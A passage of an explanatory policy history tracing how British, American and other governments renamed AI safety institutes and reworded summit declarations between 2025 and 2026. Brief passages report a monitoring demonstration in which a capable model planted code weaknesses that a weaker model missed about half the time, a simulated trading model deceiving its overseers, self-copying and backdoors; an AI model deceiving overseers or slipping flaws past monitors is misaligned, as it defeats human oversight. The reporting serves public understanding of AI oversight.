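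The challenge was only a partial replacement, because it supported people developing remedies, whereas the institute had tested leading models and published its findings. It also seems to have been temporary. In November 2025, when an MP asked about requiring AI developers to disclose bias, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied, in the past tense, that the government "ran" the challenge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, shows that he relied mainly on existing equality and data protection law and on the work of regulators.

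### Risks "from the models themselves"

The examples the government gave in its press release all involved people using AI to do harm. Kyle's quotation was about "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", and nobody quoted mentioned AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. The list of examples began with "such as", so it did not exclude loss of control, but readers could easily conclude that the institute had dropped the subject.

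Several journalists described a change in the institute's focus. Meyer wrote that it "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok", and asked Hogarth why. Under the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security", Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be "dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats".

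That reading was wrong, as Kyle's speech on the same day shows. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He also said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". In a further statement, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Hogarth said that bad actors were not the only threat and that the institute still took "oversight and control of AGI-like systems" seriously.

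Kyle supported his warnings with the institute's findings. He said that in 2024 AI models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. He thought it "almost certain" that these capabilities would keep improving, and expected new risks from AI agents that complete tasks with little human instruction.

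Kyle repeated part of this passage in the last paragraph of his letter to Onwurah. He wrote that the International AI Safety Report warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but Britain could not ignore them. He left out the stronger sentences about catastrophe. He used the same paragraph in the written statement, but added that the institute "will be critical to this mission", which made these risks part of its job. The committee published the letter on 12 March, according to the UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), more than two weeks after the written statement became public.

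Loss of control is the hardest part of the old safety agenda to fit under the word "security", which ordinarily implies an attacker. Research on control concerns what a model might do when nobody is trying to cause harm, and whether its operators would notice. A demonstration at Bletchley, which the UK AI Safety Institute described in 2024, dealt with the problem of noticing. Redwood Research, a partner of the institute, had a capable model write code with planted weaknesses and asked a less capable model to find them. The weaker model missed them about half the time. If the institute had taken "security" to mean only defence against malicious people, it would have had little reason to continue such work.

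Kyle avoided this by treating a dangerous AI system as a security risk in itself. The British government had dropped its work on bias, as the Trump administration might have wanted, but it was still concerned about dangerous AI systems, which Vance had passed over in Paris.

The institute also made smaller changes to its wording. Transformer reported that Politico had noticed the institute's website now gave "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts" as a reason for evaluating models. The old phrase suggested studying what AI does to people, including unfair treatment, while the new one is closer to emergency planning and suggests studying how well society can withstand a shock. According to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025), Politico found that several of the changes matched themes in Vance's speech.

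The institute kept the word "safety" on its website, however. It still described its aims as including "foundational safety" research, and it listed autonomous capabilities among the things it evaluated. It also left older articles online under the old name. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, for example, carried a new note at the top about the name change but kept a mission statement about "the safety of frontier AI systems".

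Several news outlets linked the new name to the US government. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported that Britain was reshaping its policy "to better align with the US". Vance's speech probably did not start the process, because the government would have needed more than the three days between the speech and the renaming to plan a new team with the Home Office and negotiate an agreement with Anthropic. But British officials had known since November that Trump would return to office, and since January what his AI policy was. They could have planned the change with him in mind and chosen some of the wording after Vance's speech.

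### Questions in Parliament

Members of Parliament asked about the institute's powers as well as its name. In March 2025 an MP, still calling it the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", asked about giving it regulatory powers over frontier models. According to Parallel Parliament, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems and would hold a public consultation "in due course". In October a member of the House of Lords asked again about binding powers. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the Lords, responded by describing the institute as a research body. She listed criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

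Ministers kept using the word "safety" to describe the institute's purpose. In a Lords debate in July 2025, Lord Vallance, the science minister, agreed that AI safety was very important and said, "That is why we formed the AI Security Institute." According to Parallel Parliament, he added that it helped companies build in the "safety requirements that are needed". Parallel Parliament also records that in March 2026 Narayan told an MP that "advancing the scientific field of AI safety" would give Britain better evidence about where advanced AI might lead.

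Loss of control also remained part of the institute's official remit. In December 2025 an MP asked about future AI systems that might evade human oversight. Narayan answered that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". In the reply, available on Parallel Parliament, he said the institute's role was to build evidence on such risks so that the government could understand them.

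Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, challenged the new name in the Lords on 26 March 2026. He said that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute and had been shifting its language from "safety" to "growth". He asked why ministers were so reluctant to put safety duties into an AI bill if safety was really protected. He also asked for a guarantee that the government would never relax safety obligations in its planned "AI growth lab", where it could modify some regulations. Lloyd replied that the lab would have "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She did not respond to his points about the institute's name or the missing bill.

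## The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Britain announced its institute's new name and remit on a single day, but a similar change in the United States took about six months. Between February and July 2025 the American institute lost its director, narrowly avoided losing much of its staff, received a new name and took on many new tasks. By July the Trump administration had almost stopped using the word "safety", but it still wanted the government to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

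### Staff cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, about a year after her appointment. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), her departure made it unclear what direction the institute would take under Trump. NIST, its parent agency, had no permanent head either, because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute.

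Two weeks later, the institute seemed close to collapse. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". NIST had roughly 3,400 employees at the time, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). The pressure came from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which was targeting probationary employees, usually those in their first year.

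Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Many of the people who ran the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories, were also on probation, and Axios expected that programme to lose more than half its staff. The threatened cuts are poor evidence of hostility to AI safety, since dismissing recent hires would shrink any new office sharply.

People who wanted to save the institute mostly used arguments that the new administration might accept, rather than arguing from safety alone. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology began by saying that closing the institute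 would not make American companies more competitive, though she also mentioned safe and effective tools.

The cuts were much smaller than people had feared. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff.

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may have been less hostile to the institute than its defenders assumed. At his confirmation hearing in January, he called NIST an "essential hub of knowledge". He wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one in cybersecurity, where NIST writes standards that companies follow voluntarily. He also wanted the rest of the world to adopt American standards, an aim that appeared in the center's instructions that June.

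### The reworded research agreement

Also in March, NIST changed what it asked of outside researchers. WIRED reported that NIST had sent a revised cooperative research agreement to the more than 280 organisations in the institute's consortium, each of which had signed a version based on the 2023 text.

The old agreement listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills members could contribute. NIST removed all three terms, along with work on tracing where digital content comes from and labelling synthetic content. In their place it added a new priority, "reducing ideological bias".

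A study of whether a model gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers would have fit easily under "AI fairness", but it is much less clear that it would count as "reducing ideological bias".

The new wording came from party politics. In their 2024 platform, Republicans accused Biden's order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on AI and promised development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" (The National, 2026). Trump's January order turned this into a policy of AI "free from ideological bias", and within two months similar wording appeared in a technical agency's research contract.

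Whitford wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (April 2025) that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. This was awkward for NIST, which has long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics. Members could still study fairness in their own laboratories, so the agreement is only weak evidence of what research they did and better evidence of what NIST now felt able to ask of them.

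The agency's public language changed more slowly. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, a web page that the agency updated on 14 March, still described the consortium as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". It also listed tools for authenticating digital content, which WIRED had found missing from the new agreement. NIST may just not have rewritten those passages yet. By July 2026 the consortium had a new name, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* told members to describe their purpose as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". In 2023 the purpose had been "safe and trustworthy" AI.

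### A late change of name

An earlier plan to rename the institute would have kept the word "safety". On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries.

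Five days later, on 3 June, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration did not publicly explain why it had dropped "Safety and Leadership". If Axios's sources were right, someone in the government had been willing to keep "safety" in the name until the last week before the announcement, and the government had come closer to settling the body's duties than its name.

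The Department of Commerce called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the headline of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). As in the British press release, "safety" appeared only in the institute's old name. The department said the center would evaluate fast-developing AI systems and identify "vulnerabilities and threats" in U.S. and foreign systems.

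In slides for an advisory committee on 10 June, NIST (2025) described the change without any of Lutnick's political language. It said that the center would be industry's main contact in government for testing and research, and would stay inside the agency. The slides also listed an acting director of NIST and acting heads for many of its offices, so few people there had a secure enough position to argue with the department.

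### The six tasks

The department gave the center six tasks. Half of them continued the institute's earlier work.

| Task in the June 2025 statement | Compared with the institute's earlier work |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, but only for "security" |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Kept, without "system autonomy" |
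| Assess American and rival AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Mostly added |
| Look for security flaws, covert behaviour and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' AI systems | Added |
| Coordinate tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept; the TRAINS taskforce already linked several of these bodies |
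| Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and ensure US dominance of AI standards | Added; cooperation with other countries' institutes not mentioned |

The center's role as industry's "primary point of contact" came from the Biden administration. The Center for Health Security (2024), a biosecurity research group, quotes the passage in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) that made the Commerce Department the "primary United States Government point of contact" for private AI developers. The memorandum, issued in October 2024, also directed the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, including tests of whether the models could speed up the development of biological weapons.

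Biden wanted "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing". The June statement from Lutnick's department kept "voluntary" for the agreements and "unclassified" for the tests, but dropped "safety" and "pre-deployment". Dropping "pre-deployment" could matter more in practice, because a test before release can still change what a company releases. But the department did not forbid testing before release, nor did it mention the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for it.

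The new tasks mostly concern competition with China. The department did not name China but clearly had it in mind when it wrote of "adversary AI systems". A government may have good security reasons to check foreign models for hidden flaws, but measuring how many people use them is closer to market research. The sixth task is even further from the institute's origins. The institute had helped found an international network on AI safety, and this task made it an advocate against other countries' rules. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* also singled out this task as new, but noted that the institute had already talked to allies about fair conditions for companies operating abroad.

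Synthetic content disappeared from the center's work. According to Nextgov, Kelly had said in March 2024 that the institute was focusing on watermarking, which marks AI-made material so that people can identify it. None of the six tasks mentions watermarks, labels or deepfakes. The tasks also omit fairness, as the March agreement did.

### "Demonstrable risks"

The center was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" in its national security tests. The department did not define "demonstrable", but in ordinary use a demonstrable risk would be one for which testers can produce evidence now. The word seems meant to exclude warnings about future systems that nobody can yet examine.

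The department probably left loss of control out of its June examples on purpose. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Biden's earlier memorandum called for tests on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. The June list has the first three in the same order but omits system autonomy, which means how well a model can act without human help. That is the subject closest to loss of control, because a system that cannot act alone is unlikely to escape its operators. The omission could still be an accident, since the words "such as" leave the list open.

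Even so, the word "demonstrable" does not exclude loss of control. Testers cannot demonstrate any catastrophe in advance, so for biological weapons they measure whether a model gives useful help and then infer how dangerous that help would be in the wrong hands. They can assess loss of control in the same way, by measuring whether a model copies itself without permission or deceives its overseers, as the simulated stock trader did in the British institute's tests.

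Inferring danger from a test is harder for loss of control than for biological and chemical weapons. People have tried to make such weapons before, so an analyst needs to show only that a model would help them. For loss of control, the analyst must argue that a model that behaves badly in a test would also do so outside it, and would be capable enough to defeat its operators. The International AI Safety Report recorded wide disagreement among its experts about how likely that was. Officials could cite this disagreement to leave the subject out or cite the tests to include it, so the phrase left much of the decision to whoever ran the center.

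The fourth task, looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in rivals' systems, gave the center another way to study the subject. A backdoor is a hidden weakness or trigger that somebody plants, so it is an ordinary security problem. But methods for finding concealed behavior in a Chinese model could also help testers find it in an American model that nobody has tampered with.

### Lutnick's charge of censorship

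Lutnick justified the change by saying that "for far too long, censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ..." He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, but gave no example of either censorship or regulation.

His claim about regulation had some basis. Biden's executive order had used the Defense Production Act, a defence supply law, to make companies report on their most powerful models. Someone who thought this stretched the law could reasonably call it regulation in the name of national security. But the order required companies to report their test results and did not require them to change what their models said. Trump had already revoked it in January, and the institute's own agreements with companies were voluntary.

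The charge of censorship is weaker. The best evidence for it is that Biden's order put work on synthetic content under "safe and secure" AI and mentioned discriminatory outputs in its definition of red-teaming. A company that expects government testers to look for such outputs may train its models to refuse more requests, which can restrict speech without any ban. But a label on an AI-made picture tells people where it came from and leaves them free to look at it. The institute's national security tests dealt with weapons and cyber-attacks, and Lutnick kept them, so he presumably did not consider them censorship.

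In his next sentence, Lutnick said the center would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece published the next day, Carvao (2025) called this "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and not to let them limit innovators. The two promises are compatible if he meant different standards, keeping those on weapons and dropping those on speech. That reading fits the list of tasks, but Lutnick did not say so explicitly.

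Carson, who had called the feared cuts a gift to China, paid more attention to the tasks than to the accusation. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was right about the tests for weapons and cyber-attacks, but his description fits the institute's work on synthetic content and international cooperation much less well.

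### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had requested in his January order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names its authors as the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies. Its text, available in a database of AI policies as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is the fullest account of which safety work the administration wanted to stop and which to expand.

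America's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The White House may have cared more about distancing NIST from these subjects than about the framework's exact text.

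Trump signed an order on "woke AI" the same day. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order bars federal agencies from buying chatbots that show partisan bias, which it associates with diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism". The order calls these "an existential threat to reliable AI". Two years earlier, people at AI summits had used "existential" to describe threats that could end humanity.

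Brookings, a Washington think tank, made Lutnick's accusation against his own administration, arguing that the deletions and the purchasing rule sounded like censorship from above. A large customer's preferences can influence what a company builds for everyone, even though the government has a right to choose which chatbots it buys and companies can still sell others to the public. The same kind of indirect pressure might have supported Lutnick's complaint about Biden.

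Under the plan, the center was also to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate. In Munich, Kyle had said that Britain's scientists would not decide what counts as bias. The American center now had to make that kind of judgement, though only about models from a rival country.

Deepfakes returned to NIST's work through America's AI Action Plan, which warned that fake evidence could mislead the courts and asked NIST to consider turning an existing programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline. The plan also praised a new law against sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. As in Britain, work on false content remained acceptable when it concerned crime or evidence, but not when it required the government to judge public debate. NIST also continued to use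 the word "misinformation". Its consortium page of July 2026 announces a group that will work with a research agency serving the intelligence services to study misinformation and other flaws in language models.

The plan covered a broader range of frontier risks than the June statement. It said that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", which includes risks that nobody can yet demonstrate. It named cyber-attacks and new security vulnerabilities, and added nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to the chemical and biological weapons in the June statement. The center was to lead evaluations of these risks in partnership with developers and keep the tests up to date.

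America's AI Action Plan argued for testing American models mainly on the grounds that, because the United States led in AI, dangers in its own models were probably a preview of what its adversaries would soon have. This gives a government that dislikes regulation a reason to test its own companies' products, since the results are useful even if officials never restrict a release.

Loss of control was not on the plan's list of risks either, but the plan proposed a research programme on control, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and resistance to attack. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, would lead the programme together with the center and the National Science Foundation.

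The administration wanted this research mainly because the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Safety researchers want much the same knowledge to detect when a model is working against its operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore described the research as central to the plan and listed it among six areas where the administration would increase oversight and reduce risks. The word "safety" appears in the body of the plan only in the phrase "safety-critical".

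The administration opposed "onerous" AI rules but was willing to go beyond voluntary measures in biosecurity, because AI might help someone make a pathogen. Its plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders and verify their customers. The administration also wanted ways to enforce this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' word.

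*America's AI Action Plan* named the center in more than a dozen recommendations, from security standards for data centers to planning for AI failures, and urged agencies to recruit leading researchers for it. It was doubtful that the center could do all this. Axios had reported in May that the administration wanted to cut NIST's budget, although Americans for Responsible Innovation said the proposal maintained funding for AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy proposal that lists loss of human control among the risks of more capable systems, calls the center's funding "precarious" and says it lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently.

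## Which other governments kept the word and which dropped it, 2025 to early 2026

Britain and the United States had founded the first two AI safety institutes, but by June 2025 neither had a body by that name. Most governments that had followed their example kept the word "safety". Joint bodies and statements changed more. The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 did not contain the word. Governments seem to have used it more freely at home than in texts they had to agree on with the United States.

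### The Network drops "Safety Institutes"

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They confirmed that the network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They do not seem to have settled on an abbreviation. British officials write NAAIMES, while slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, 2026) use NAAIMIES.

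The official reasons were vague. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of 9 December, cited the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. Neither reason explains why the Network dropped "safety", since it had worked on testing methods from the start. As it had with its own institute in February, the government used "safety" only in the old name. It did not mention risks, but it said a good deal about trust, which it called vital to the adoption of AI and so to jobs and innovation.

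In the trade press, MLex led with the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* reminded readers that Britain's institute had made a similar change ten months earlier.

One likely reason is that the old name no longer fitted the members. Britain, the United States, France and the European Union all sent bodies without "safety" in their names. But the Network had used the old name even though the French and EU bodies never had the word in theirs, so the British and American changes probably mattered more.

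The new name may also have made it easier for the Americans to stay. The Commerce Department had left cooperation with other countries' institutes off its new center's list of tasks, and its officials could more easily justify a meeting about measurement than one about safety. This is an inference, because the British press release did not discuss American views.

The members could have chosen "security" or "standards" if they had only wanted to follow London and Washington. They chose "measurement", which was more neutral because countries can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on why it is dangerous. The Network's first guidance document, finished in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, is similarly neutral. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define a test's aim, pick benchmarks,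 make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best, keep logs and find errors. Most of this guidance could apply to testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether it gives stereotyped career advice.

Britain, which had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, also became the Network's coordinator. The United States had led the launch of the Network and remained a member. The press release describes the coordinator's role only as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement.

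The old name was still in use in March 2026, when Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* referred to "an international network of safety institutes". It also said that the US center convened the network, although Britain had become coordinator three months earlier.

### Most national institutes kept their names

Outside Britain and the United States, no government in this survey removed "safety" from its institute's name in this period, and Australia used the word in the name of a new body.

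| Government | Body in early 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods and guidance, mostly for businesses |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Research and testing inside a state electronics research institute |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Testing methods and research, from a university centre |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI | Research on AI risks, in government laboratories and through outside grants |
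| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Coordinating research at universities and other partners |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | Monitoring and testing AI, and advising government |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Coordinating existing state bodies that evaluate AI |
| European Union | AI Office | Enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |

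Japan kept both the word and its broad meaning. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state in which safety and fairness are maintained, personal data is protected, systems are secure against attack, and people can verify how they work. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic risks, and is close to the one in the founding paper of Britain's institute. A study of biased career advice clearly counts as safety research under it. It also treats security as one part of safety, whereas British ministers had made security the larger category.

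The same report lists how countries differ over the scope of AI safety and adds that in the United States the scope "has been further expanded to include national security". Many American and British commentators had described the events of 2025 as a retreat from safety, but officials in Tokyo saw them as adding to its scope.

J-AISI's broad definition has some institutional backing. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, including the police and the ministries for defence, health, education and agriculture. Its security team published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems in March 2025, but most of the institute's output is for companies that want to use AI without trouble: a guide to red-teaming, a guide to data quality, and a free evaluation tool, released in September 2025, that turns its guidance into tests a company can run. It also has working groups on healthcare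 and robots. Very little of this resembles the tests for weapons and cyber-attacks in London.

Even Japan softened the wording of its national policy. According to J-AISI, the government's 2024 innovation strategy had a heading on "Ensuring AI safety and security" and made the institute the central body for AI safety. The institute's list of AI items in the 2025 strategy instead includes "responsible use" and a balance between promoting innovation and "risk management". The institute now says it will use AI safety to "drive innovation" as well as to address risks. Kyle had linked security to growth in much the same way, but Japan kept the word "safety".

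Canada's institute ended up with the same abbreviation as the American one, although the C stands for "Canadian" in its name and "Center" in the American name. By mid-2026 it was arguing that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on biological weapons or ways around safeguards. A British or American security official would probably agree. UK AISI published this advice together with notes from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, on testing whole systems instead of just the underlying models, and from INESIA, on what to test first when money and staff are short. The subjects of the three notes don't indicate which ones came from a "safety" institute.

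Australia is the clearest evidence against a general retreat, because its government chose a new name after seeing Britain and the United States drop the word. It announced its AI Safety Institute in late November 2025, less than two weeks before the Network, of which it was a founding member, dropped the same phrase. South Korea went further and wrote its national AI safety institute into its framework law on AI, which has been in force since January 2026.

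The other three are harder to classify. India announced its institute in January 2025, before the American and British changes, and did not join the Network. France set up INESIA the same month, shortly before the Paris summit. The English version of its name has "Security", but the French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so France neither kept the English term nor rejected it. The EU's AI Office never had either word in its name, though it has a unit for AI safety. More importantly, it can enforce the law, which none of the others can do.

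### Laws and guidelines with "safety" in them

Lawmakers and regulators also kept using "safety" in 2025, often for the severe risks that the Bletchley signatories had called "particular safety risks". In July the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. One chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, is titled "Safety and Security", so the Commission did not have to choose between the two words. Under this chapter, developers must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Elon Musk's company xAI signed this chapter but declined the other two, on transparency and copyright.

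California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has "Transparency" in its official title but requires companies to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. It also requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

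Federal policy was moving the other way. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose part of their federal broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state rules.

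The order's only named example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump said might force models to give false answers, so his main complaint was again about bias. The order does not name the Californian or New York laws, but it required the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and disclosure is the main tool of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The only kind of safety the order mentions is child safety, which Trump listed among the subjects the proposed federal law should leave to the states.

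The word still appeared in some federal documents. Brookings notes that in April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and to keep strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy. That guidance covered the government's own use of AI, where agencies have to deal with the consequences of buying a faulty system, whatever their leaders think of AI safety as a cause.

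China kept "safety" in the English title of its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, after Britain had changed to "security". This is weaker evidence, because the Chinese title uses *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese authorities had to choose between the two only for foreign readers. The second version covers flaws in models, attacks on them, harmful content and loss of human control.

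The International AI Safety Report kept its title too. A year after the first full edition, Bengio's group produced a second in time for the New Delhi summit. According to Brookings, it covers practical measures in more detail, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Brookings names Britain as the publisher, so the British government was still publishing the best-known document with "safety" in its title after removing the word from its institute's name.

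### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in the series in February 2026 and named it the "AI Impact Summit". IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, said in its background note that the aim was to move from political statements to measurable results, especially for developing countries. The summit had three principles, called Sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven themes, called Chakras. One theme was "Safe and Trusted AI", and the others covered skills, inclusion, energy use, science, access to computing power and data, and AI for social good.

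By "safe", IndiaAI meant something that had little to do with weapons or loss of control. It worried that poorer countries lacked the tools to check AI systems, such as audits, automatic bias detection, and safety tests before release, and warned that effective oversight could become a privilege of rich countries. It proposed sharing these tools widely instead of "relying solely on regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation". This position combined an old concern of the safety institutes, bias, with the dislike of regulation that Vance had expressed in Paris.

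The theme's name changed shortly before the summit, at least on paper. Free Press Journal's *‘India AI Impact Summit 2026’ To Focus On 7 Chakras* (2026) shows that the government's public statement of 8 February still used "Safe and Trusted AI". Two days later, EU diplomats received a revised draft of the declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), in which the matching section was headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The negotiators may have made the change in an earlier draft while the public programme kept the original name.

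India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text, which has the same wording on security as that draft. One sentence seems to be adapted from the 2023 Bletchley declaration, whose signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits any mention of ways to address the risks.

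Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today. A text that all these governments could sign was unlikely to be specific about dangers. The AFP report describes the declaration as cautious about safety risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of the three.

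The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this time. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that the American signature showed what kind of agenda it was, "one that is AI-industry approved". Brookings took a milder but compatible view, that Washington might be open to voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding rules. India wrote "secure" instead of "safe", and no negotiator has explained the change in the published texts. The timing is consistent with an attempt to win over the Americans, but Britain also preferred "security".

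In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who headed the American delegation, welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic", because international meetings still had "a general atmosphere of fear". His main example was the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. He said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said the public would adopt AI only if people trusted it, and that earning that trust required both regulation and other measures.

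Kratsios was partly right about the meetings. Bengio presented the new report in New Delhi, and non-profit groups ran sessions on safety and evaluation around the main programme. Brookings put attendance at 300,000 and thought the event was more like a trade show than a policy conference, but concluded that "AI safety abides". It survived mostly as a technical subject, with speakers discussing how hard it is to test models that already get nearly full marks on existing benchmarks.

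Companies also made new promises at the summit, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Their earlier "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", made in Seoul, were about severe risks and included a promise not to release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two New Delhi promises, one about data on how people use AI and the other about evaluating models in more languages. These could be useful, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

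### Counting the words in four declarations

A count across four texts shows how far the summits' language had moved. They are the Bletchley Declaration, as the UK government published it; the leaders' declaration in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024); the Paris statement, as the French presidency issued it on 11 February 2025; and the New Delhi declaration.

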